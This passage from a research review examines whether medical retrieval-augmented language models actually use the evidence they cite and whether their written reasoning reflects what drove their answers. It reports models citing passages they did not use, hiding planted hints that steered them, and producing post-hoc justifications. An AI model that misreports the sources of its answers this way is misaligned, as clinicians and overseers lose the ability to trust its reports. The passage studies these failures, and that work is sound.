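The results are also better evidence of how the model picks citations than of where its answers come from. The document that originally supported the phrase was still in the prompt, so the model could have taken the answer from it and cited the doctored document because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the extra text did not change how the model produced its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

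Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined those states in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer's components output lists of numbers called activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that component carries information about the difference between the prompts.

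Both of their prompts asked the same question, such as what the capital of Uganda is. One included a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other an irrelevant sentence of the same form. At the end of the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred starting a citation to ending the sentence. If L is the strength of this preference, the effect of a patch from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is

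score = (L patched − L irrelevant) / (L relevant − L irrelevant)

If L is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises L from −2 to 1 scores 3/6, or 0.5, meaning it has restored half of the model's tendency to cite.

Many components contributed to citation, and no single one controlled it. Disrupting one component could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The process began by matching names. An early layer marked "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried this mark to the same word in the question. Patching the activation at that word could switch citation on or off, although the question was identical in both prompts.

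The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important, although they should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the decision to cite may happen in parallel with the production of the answer instead of depending on it. When they multiplied the outputs of the citation components by 1.2, more than 90% of the missing citations appeared, and the answers stayed about as accurate as before. At least in this model, the frequency of citation can change without much effect on the answers.

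A citation process based on matching names would work poorly for the metformin question, because nearly every passage that the search returns will mention metformin. However, this study used a small model and one-sentence documents. When van Dort and Heuss moved to questions that needed several documents, the model cited exactly the right ones in only 0.1% of cases, and in 2.4% after they amplified the same components. Patching could in principle answer questions that tests from outside the model cannot, such as whether a dose was already fixed before information from the passage reached it. Researchers would need to patch the answer itself to do this, whereas this study patched the decision to cite.

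### Removing passages and scoring the answer

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. The two can differ even when the model uses nothing from memory. For example, a model may misread a passage and give a wrong dose that no passage supports, even though the misread passage caused it.

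The simplest contributive method is leave-one-out. The researcher keeps the model's answer R to the question Q fixed and computes how probable it was with all the passages C in the prompt. She then removes passage i and computes the probability again:

score of passage i = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without i, Q)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model only has to score existing text. To trace one claim, the researcher scores only that claim's tokens, given the earlier part of the answer.

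Suppose a search for a metformin limit returns a guideline, a review that repeats the guideline's limit, and a passage about asthma inhalers that has no effect on the model's answer. The probabilities below are invented.

| Relevant passages in the prompt | Probability of "1,000 mg" |
|---|---|
| Guideline and review | 92% |
| Guideline only | 90% |
| Review only | 88% |
| Neither | 60% |

The guideline's leave-one-out score is log(0.92/0.88), or about 0.04, and the review's is about 0.02. Removing both passages lowers the log-probability by 0.43, more than six times the sum of their scores. The individual scores are low because when one passage is removed, the other still supports the answer.

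ContextCite reduces this problem by removing passages in random combinations. In each run, every passage has a 50% chance of staying in the prompt. The software records the probability p of the original answer and converts it to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better than a probability does. It then fits

logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v is 1 for a passage that stayed in and 0 for one that was out. The weight w is the passage's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets small weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter for any one statement. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

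When the formula is fitted to all the combinations in the table without LASSO's penalty, the weights are 1.12 for the guideline, 0.92 for the review and zero for the inhaler passage. Leave-one-out on the same logit scale would give 0.45, 0.25 and zero. The duplicates get substantial weight in the fitted formula because some combinations include one without the other. Because only two passages matter, these weights are also their Shapley values. The formula is an approximation, and it predicts a 68% chance of the right dose with neither passage when the true figure is 60%. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, warn that such shortcuts can fail when parts of the context interact. For example, one passage might give a limit for biguanides while another identifies metformin as a biguanide.

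The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since leave-one-out needs a separate run for every piece of text it scores. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses smaller models as stand-ins for the large one, but the smaller the stand-in, the less closely its scores match the large model's. Liaw and colleagues prove that the number of runs depends only on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt, if the model's output responds smoothly enough to partial removals. They tested their method on a model with 1 billion parameters.

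The alternative that takes the least computation is to credit the passage whose wording or meaning most resembles the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, found that this works almost perfectly when the other passages are about unrelated topics. When the other passages were on the same topic but did not contain the answer, these similarity measures did no better than chance, while leave-one-out was almost unaffected. A medical search returns mostly passages on the same topic, so similarity to the question is a poor guide to what the model used. Leave-one-out has a weakness with long prompts, however. Liu and colleagues' measure of how much the model relied on its evidence fell by nearly 40% each time they doubled the number of passages.

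None of these methods can detect that the model used a passage if it would very likely have given the same answer from memory. If the model would answer 1,000 mg with 92% probability from memory alone, a passage that supports this dose scores about zero, whether or not the model used it. This is another case of overdetermination, and removing passages at random doesn't help because it can't remove the model's memory.

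### Comparing token probabilities with and without the evidence

Another method removes all the passages at once and examines only the token that carries the fact in question. In "the highest safe dose is 1,000 mg a day", most of the words are about equally likely with or without the guideline. Averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the one change that matters. The token contrast for a value v is

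log p(v | C, Q, earlier text) − log p(v | Q, earlier text)

If the guideline raises the probability of "1,000" from 60% to 90%, the contrast is 0.41. If the probability was already 97% and the guideline raises it to 98%, the contrast is 0.01. The method treats a small contrast as a sign that the value came from the model's memory. A variant compares entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Evidence lowers entropy sharply when it settles a question the model was uncertain about, but barely changes it when the model already gave the answer a high probability.

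Like a low divergence score in Le and colleagues' method, a small contrast shows only that the model could predict the value without the passage. The model may still have used the passage when it was present.

### A test of the tracing methods

In *Cited but Unused* (November 2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge compared these methods with labels from an experiment. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and its retrieved passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the new answer gave the false value, they labelled the claim contextual, meaning that the model had used the passages. If it repeated the original number, they labelled the claim parametric, or from memory. They discarded cases where the new answer gave neither value.

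They asked 800 general-knowledge questions of five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with five passages for each question.

| Model | Claims from memory | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5% to 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1% to 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0% to 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4% to 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6% to 19.4% |

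The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for their other claims. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037, but cited two edited passages that gave the year as 1866.

The rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. In their main experiment, Abbas and colleagues moved years by 18 to 40, and the rate was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. The rates fell to 4.6% and 8.5% when they moved years by only 2 to 5, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so the higher rates partly measure resistance to implausible evidence. The rate also depended on the number of example answers in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four.

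An early version of the experiment also had a flaw that inflated the share of answers labelled "from memory". The software edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in the text. If a model took 2016 from the title, its answer was still labelled "from memory". The team discovered this when human reviewers disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles as well, and discarding questions that contained the original value, lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2% and for Llama from 22.3% to 15.7%. Anyone who edits a dose in a guideline for a similar test would need to check the headings, tables and question for the old figure.

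In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value from the edited passages but also mentioned the value from its memory and warned that the source might be wrong. Qwen2.5-7B did this once and Llama five times. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as contextual because they reported what was in the passages. Excluding them would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Such answers may be the most useful kind for a clinician, because they include both values and a warning that the two conflict.

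The team used these labels to measure how well each method identifies claims from memory. Their measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | Range over six models | Average |
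|---|---|---|
| Token contrast (entropy) | 0.697 to 0.877 | 0.79 |
| Contrast over the whole sentence (ConSens) | 0.619 to 0.751 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 to 0.667 | 0.61 |
| Text entailment | 0.452 to 0.553 | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which was tested only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507. The token contrast scored highest on the smallest model, at 0.877, but that score is based on only six claims from memory.

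Citation support is usually checked automatically by text entailment, here with a small language model. Abbas and colleagues argue that this check fails because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That argument is sound for ordinary use, where even a perfect check would find support whether the answer came from memory or from the passage, but it can't explain all of this result. When they limited the check on Qwen2.5-7B to cited passages, none of the passages cited for the 35 claims from memory contained the claimed value, because the edit had removed it. The cited passage contained the value for 96.5% of the contextual claims. Searching for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet the entailment model scored 0.532. So the experiment also shows that these small entailment models miss contradictory numbers, which would be a serious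 fault in a check on drug doses.

Leave-one-out and ContextCite score poorly for a different reason. They measure the effect of removing a passage, while the labels record the effect of editing it. If a system follows its passages but can also answer from memory, its claims are labelled contextual because they change when the passage is edited, yet removing the passage has little effect. The low scores therefore show that the effect of removal is a poor substitute for the effect of an edit, not that leave-one-out measures removal badly.

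Even the token contrast mostly detects whether the model can produce the right value without any passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the claims. In the experiment, 13.2% of these claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the claims for which it could not. For the other 191 of the 220, the model followed the edited passage. Within the 220, the AUROC fell to 0.651. The researchers also gave the method an unfair advantage by specifying which number to examine. When it had to scan every number in the answer, its score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

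A warning based on these scores would often be wrong, because for every model, fewer than half of the claims that the detector ranked as most suspicious came from memory. If missing a claim from memory is no worse than raising a false alarm, a system would do better to flag nothing. If it is five times worse, flagging 35% of the claims from Qwen2.5-14B would reduce total errors, weighted by severity, by 46%, the largest reduction for any model.

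Abbas and colleagues studied general questions, numerical claims, and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to clinical products. The evidence is mixed on whether leading models answer from memory even more often. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose with size, but the commercial models in Windisch and colleagues' study, which were told to rely on the supplied text, nearly always followed falsified abstracts.

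### Training a model to report what influenced it

Tracing an answer would be simpler if the model could state whether a passage had changed it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (*Did the Model Use That?*, October 2026) tested whether models can do this and trained some to do it better. They are a different group from the one behind MedMisBench.

The researchers tested whether a piece of information in the prompt, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, influenced a model's answer by removing it. The model answers a question once with the information and four times without it. The information is influential if the first answer agrees with it and at most one of the other four does. It is not influential if the first answer disagrees with it, or if at least three of the other four agree with it. The researchers excluded cases where the first answer and exactly two of the other four agreed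 with it.

Eleven leading models had to end their answers by naming any information they had relied on. In the main test, which used suggestions from users, nine models acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases but also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of suggestion, was therefore (55 + 77)/2, or 66%. That was the highest of the eleven, and guessing would give 50%.

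Zhou and colleagues collected a model's answers, measured influence by removal, and rewrote only the final statement so that it was true. They then trained the model on the corrected answers. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reached a balanced accuracy of 85% to 90% on suggestions. Qwen3-8B rose from 49% to 86%. Answers that agree with the suggestion are harder because the model may have known them already. On those, Qwen3-8B rose from 49% to 77%.

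The training also covered retrieved passages, and some of the improvement carried over to longer passages that another team had written to argue for wrong answers to science questions. On these passages, Qwen3-8B improved from 66% to between 77% and 84%, depending on the training run. The three models tested reached only 75% to 79% when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, as it would if a search returned two guidelines with different limits.

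Influence here means that removing the information changes the answer. A perfectly trained model that could give a metformin dose without the guideline would therefore report that it had relied on nothing, even when the guideline was supplied. That report would be true by this definition, but a physician could easily take it to mean that the dose has no source. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that "none" means no measured change in the answer and does not rule out that the model used the information internally. They advise that in high-stakes settings these reports should accompany tests that remove the information and rerun the model, rather than replace them.

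### What anyone could certify about one clinical answer

Suppose a hospital runs its own retrieval system and has kept the exact prompt that produced an answer of 1,000 mg. A pharmacist can read the cited guideline to confirm that it contains this limit. The hospital can also confirm that the answer depends on the guideline if, when it reruns the prompt, the model answers 1,000 mg only when the guideline is present and switches to 500 mg when the guideline's limit is changed to 500 mg.

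Such a test takes more than a few runs. If the system answered 1,000 mg in 90% of 50 runs with the guideline and 60% of 50 without it, the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 46. A hospital with access to the token probabilities could estimate the effect with fewer runs, but many commercial models do not provide them.

If the dose stays the same without the guideline, the hospital still can't certify that the system didn't use the guideline, because the guideline and another source may each have been enough to produce that dose. Activation patching might one day show which source the system used, but none of the studies here has used it to trace a medical answer.

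Nor can reruns fully explain the one answer that the physician saw. They measure only how the system tends to respond to that prompt.

Physicians who use a commercial product can do even less, because they usually can't remove or edit the passages it retrieves. The vendor could test a large sample of questions and publish how often the answers follow the evidence. If the dose in the answer changed to match the edited passage in all of 300 plausible edits, the vendor could be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar questions was below about 1%. A physician could reasonably rely on that figure for a question like those in the sample, but it would be a rate for the product and wouldn't show whether the answer about her patient followed the evidence.

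## Whether the written reasoning shows what the evidence did

A physician who can't remove or edit the passages behind an answer may still be able to read the model's reasoning, because many models write out their steps in a chain of thought before they answer. In their review of medical reasoning models, *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) list "built-in interpretability" as an advantage of several models because they print these steps. If the steps were a reliable record, the physician could tell from them whether a dose came from the guideline or from the model's memory.

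### A cause, a report, both or neither

Written reasoning can affect the answer, because a model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own. It can also describe what affected the answer. A text can have either property without the other. In the metformin case, suppose the model writes "The guideline limits the dose to 1,000 mg at this eGFR" and then answers 1,000 mg. The sentence could be

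- both a cause and a true report, if the guideline led to the sentence and the sentence led to the answer,
- only a true report, if the guideline had already settled the answer and deleting the sentence would change nothing,
- only a cause, if the model took the figure from memory, credited it to the guideline and then copied it into the answer, or
- neither, if memory settled the answer and the sentence merely agrees with it.

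In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. They reserve "unfaithful" for decorative reasoning that also misdescribes what drove the answer.

Written reasoning can help a model even when the logic is unsound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on school mathematics with valid worked steps. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid steps. A physician who finds a logical error in the reasoning therefore can't conclude that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

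### Deleting or altering the steps

A researcher can test whether the written reasoning causes the answer by changing the reasoning and letting the model finish from there. Xu and colleagues did this with 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted a step, replaced a key word, swapped neighbouring steps or inserted a neutral sentence. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score.

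The answers mostly did not need the text as written. The text may still have influenced them, because the model could reread the question and rewrite the missing steps. Accuracy can also stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse. The open models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (*Position, Not Provenance*, 2026) got the opposite result with a more targeted edit. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, two small models that answer questions about medical images. They changed one clinical fact in the model's own reasoning, kept only edits that implied a different answer, and made the model answer immediately. LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit 73.5% of the time and MedGemma's 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing any facts altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers,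 respectively.

The two results are compatible because a model may not need a piece of text to reach its answer, but falsifying that text can still change the answer, as with retrieved passages. The reasoning in the imaging study was very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, so the edited fact often amounted to the answer. For example, a sentence reporting an enlarged heart largely settles whether the heart is enlarged. When the edit swapped left and right, the models followed it only 17% and 47% of the time.

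The position of the text mattered too. When Bhowal and colleagues presented the edited reasoning as outside evidence instead of placing it where the model's own reasoning would be, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time.

### Removing the facts that the reasoning quotes

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. This removed facts about the patient, to test whether the reasoning identified facts that the answer needed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) incorrectly describes the experiment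 as redacting reasoning steps.

| Model | Accuracy with the full question | Accuracy with one quotation removed | Removals that changed the answer | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

In Afolabi and colleagues' study, removals spoiled more answers than they corrected for all three models, as the drops in accuracy confirm. (The paper's text gives Claude's drop as 1 point, but its table gives 8, which fits the other columns.) Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that removals helped more often than they harmed, and take this as a sign of post-hoc rationalisation. But one column is a share of the right answers and the other a share of the wrong ones. ChatGPT had 92 right answers and only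 8 wrong ones, so an average removal spoiled between four and five answers and corrected between two and three. Some of the corrections may also be random variation between runs.

The finding that only about one removal in ten changed the answer is more informative, but exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In one example, the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still described the baby's repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections. The remaining clues still supported the answer, so the reasoning may have named a fact the model used even though removing it made no difference. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one item at a time gives only a lower bound on each item's influence.

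### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", naming a wrong option. Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. ChatGPT and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but followed it about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned it.

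The software that counted these mentions looked for set phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones. It also searched only the two to four sentences that the models wrote for the reader. Some models first write a much longer reasoning trace, which commercial providers usually withhold. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the traces with the final responses on 1,153 of their medical questions, each with an added sentence that either made a fabricated clinical claim or simply asserted a wrong answer. The two open models failed to mention the added sentence in only 2% to 19% of their traces, but in a far larger share of their final responses.

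| Model | Responses that omitted the fabricated evidence | Responses that omitted the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 87% |

Omitting the added sentence from a response is misleading only if that sentence affected the answer. In this experiment, responses that didn't mention the fabricated evidence had usually not followed it. Only 2% to 15% of them chose the wrong option it supported, compared with 61% to 88% of responses that didn't mention the assertion.

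Reasoning can also pass an influence on to the answer without mentioning it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model reached the false answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace at successive points, placed the opening part after the original question, which lacked the added sentence, and sampled 30 answers. Any shift towards the false answer then had to come through the reasoning. The false answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the trace when the added sentence was fabricated evidence, and almost three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The researchers chose cases where the added sentence had a clear effect, so the result doesn't show how common such unmentioned influence is.

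### Changing the evidence and watching both

A researcher can also edit the evidence and check whether the reasoning and the answer change together. Xu and colleagues changed a patient's age or sex, reversed a finding such as "reports fever", or swapped a word such as "acute" for "chronic". The table shows the outcomes for the 11 models whose reasoning they could read.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
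|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one case, the question was edited from acute to chronic mountain sickness, but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and answered with the same drug. Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% figure as their main evidence that the reasoning is decorative. But two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of a sample of edits, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A careful physician might also leave a detail out of the written reasoning if it didn't affect the answer.

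The 16.6% look worse because the answer changed and the reasoning contained no hint of why. But the models changed their answers about as often after edits that kept the clinical content as after edits that altered it, so many of these changes may have been unrelated to the edit's meaning.

Changing the metformin limit to 500 mg would be a sharper test, because it also changes the correct answer under the guideline. If the reasoning gave the new limit but the answer stayed at 1,000 mg, the reasoning would be a poor guide to the answer. If both changed to 500 mg, the passage would have influenced both, but perhaps separately. The researcher would still have to edit the reasoning to find out whether the passage affected the answer through it.

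### Reasoning against memory

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, sets a model's reasoning against its parametric knowledge. "Retrieval" in the paper means recall from the model's own memory, and no system in the study searched for documents.

They started with questions that each model had answered correctly. They disturbed the reasoning by adding a line to the end of it, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B". They disturbed the memory by training the model further until it associated the question with a wrong answer. Each change could alter the final answer in every model and subject they tested. When both changes favored the same wrong answer, the effect was larger than that of either alone. When the changes favored different wrong answers, the models sometimes gave the one suggested in the reasoning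 and sometimes the one learned in training. R1-Llama-8B, for example, gave each of these answers 38% of the time.

Sometimes the model gave the planted answer along with reasoning that supported it, which Wang and colleagues call post-hoc explanation. This was more common in models trained to reason by imitating another model's output than in models trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also tracked the probabilities step by step. In some cases the planted answer was the most probable answer at every step, so the reasoning looks like a justification of an answer the model already favoured.

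Models trained by reinforcement learning resisted both changes better. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models rely more on their reasoning. Xu and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from a similar observation, taking answers that survive altered reasoning as evidence that the reasoning is decorative. An unchanged answer fits both interpretations. Planted memories also had less effect on these models, which gives Wang and colleagues some further support. But the line they added to the reasoning was an appeal to authority, which a model could reasonably disregard while relying on the rest of its reasoning.

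The questions came from general knowledge and science exams, so the percentages may not apply to clinical use. The method could still be useful in medicine because it changes a model's memory, which nobody can switch off. A researcher could train a copy of a model to remember a limit of 2,000 mg, give it the guideline with a limit of 1,000 mg, and then record the dose in its answer and the source named in its reasoning.

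### The same test on chest X-rays

Explanations of image models often take the form of a highlighted region instead of a text. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested such explanations on cases where they had first established which region mattered. They asked six open models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, using images on which experts had marked it. They kept a case only if

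- the model answered correctly,
- its answer changed when image-editing software removed the finding from the marked region, and
- its answer stayed the same when the software edited the rest of the image.

This left 1,880 cases with direct answers and 2,060 with written reasoning. They scored 11 existing attribution methods by how much each method's region overlapped the experts' region. Overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. With direct answers, the best of the 11 reached 39%, 14% and 23% on the three image collections. The method that scored 39% did so by highlighting nearly everything, which covered 99.9% of the experts' region, but only 39% of what it highlighted lay inside that region.

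Asking the model to mark its own evidence, the closest equivalent to written reasoning, gave overlaps of only 8%, 2% and 8%. These may be low partly because such models are bad at giving coordinates.

Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, hides one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung, and picks the one whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's output. It scored 54%, 15% and 33%. It has some advantage in this test because the test also defines the right region by intervention. MedFocus takes its list of regions from the collection on which it scored highest.

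Only 2.3% of the questions passed the filter when Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered directly. The model got some of the others wrong, and for the rest it may have used another part of the image or the editing may have failed. The scores therefore show how well the methods work when the answer clearly depends on one known region.

When the models wrote out their reasoning, MedFocus more often found a region that mattered. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models use the anatomy more consistently. But their measure adds up the drops in probability over every token, so a longer output can reach the threshold more easily even if each token depends no more on the image.

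### What a reader can still check

A clinician may be able to check an answer without knowing whether the written reasoning produced it. If the reasoning lists an eGFR of 38, a guideline range of 30 to 44 and a limit of 1,000 mg, she can check the first against the patient's record and the other two against the guideline. Xu and colleagues accept that decorative reasoning can be useful in this way.

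*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians diagnosed radiology cases 7.2% more accurately with step-by-step explanations than with the model's standard output. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for signs that something outside the clinical evidence had steered an answer. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers, it caught 46% of the corrupted answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's trace, and 78% after the researchers described what to look for. With the same description, it caught only 23% when it read the final response, so the trace was more useful even though it was not a complete record. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the description came from the same data.

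Readers without medical training may get less from an explanation. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate, from 1 to 5, the three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum.

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (laypeople) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
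| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople trusted all three about equally and found the least complete answers easiest to understand. Neither group could judge whether an explanation reflected what had caused the answer, so these ratings measure how good the answers seemed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a larger study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions. A persuasive explanation made laypeople trust the tool more whether it was right or wrong, but this effect was much weaker among people with clinical training.

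Checking the steps also can't reveal what the reasoning leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest errors for readers to detect, and readers who trusted the model more caught fewer errors. Every step the physician checks may be right even though the reasoning omits a retrieved passage that gives a lower dose.

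## Trials with clinicians, on written cases and in live care

A clinician who reads a model's answer may check its sources and reasoning before deciding what to do. To find out whether the answer changes the decision, researchers randomly give some clinicians a tool and compare them with others who don't have it. Most of these trials use written cases, which experts can score and which put no patient at risk. A few take place in working clinics and follow the patients afterwards. Nearly all the trials test access to a complete tool, so they can show that the tool changed care but not whether retrieved evidence played any part.

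### GPT-4 and written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave written cases to 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

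The physicians therefore gained little from a tool that did better than they did. They may have rejected its good suggestions, or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest gain, a common problem with written-case trials. For example, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) calculated that detecting a difference of 16 percentage points would take 35 physicians per group.

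In a second trial led by Goh, published in 2025, GPT-4 did help. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians made management decisions about cases based on real patients, with new information arriving in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with conventional resources alone (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Because GPT-4 caused the extra time, the 6.5 points are a fair estimate of the effect of access, but some of the gain may have come from thinking for longer. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, although the confidence interval for that comparison ran from 9 points worse to 7 points better.

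Models have improved greatly since these trials. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), epocrates' summary of a study in *Science*, reports that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. Newer models have since overtaken o1. However, Goh and colleagues' first trial shows that physicians may not benefit from the better advice a better model gives.

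Both of Goh's trials measured what a chatbot adds for a physician who already has access to the literature, because physicians in the comparison groups could look things up as usual. Neither trial tested retrieved evidence.

### Physicians who could see the sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the role of evidence more directly. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and searches up to twice more if it judges that it hasn't found enough. It then passes the ten best passages to a model, here Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam questions. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own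 answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows all 736 decisions.

| | Right at first | Wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after seeing CORA | 498 | 110 | 608 |
| Wrong after seeing CORA | 23 | 105 | 128 |
| Total | 521 | 215 | 736 |

In 17 of the 23 cases where a physician abandoned a correct answer, CORA had given a wrong one. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer, so some answers evidently changed for reasons other than its advice. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without seeing CORA, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from reconsidering alone. Their counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions studied. As in Goh and colleagues' first trial, the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting the model's answer.

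The team then looked at the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's answer usually followed that answer, whether it was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues argue that displaying citations made incorrect answers look well founded. That is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it, because every physician saw citations and the researchers didn't vary the citations' quality independently of the answer. The physicians also rated the passages after reading CORA's answer, so a physician who was unsure of her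 own answer may have found CORA's convincing and then read the passage as supporting it. Her rating would then be a result of her being persuaded, and the citation need not have contributed. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful cases are few and the comparison is observational.

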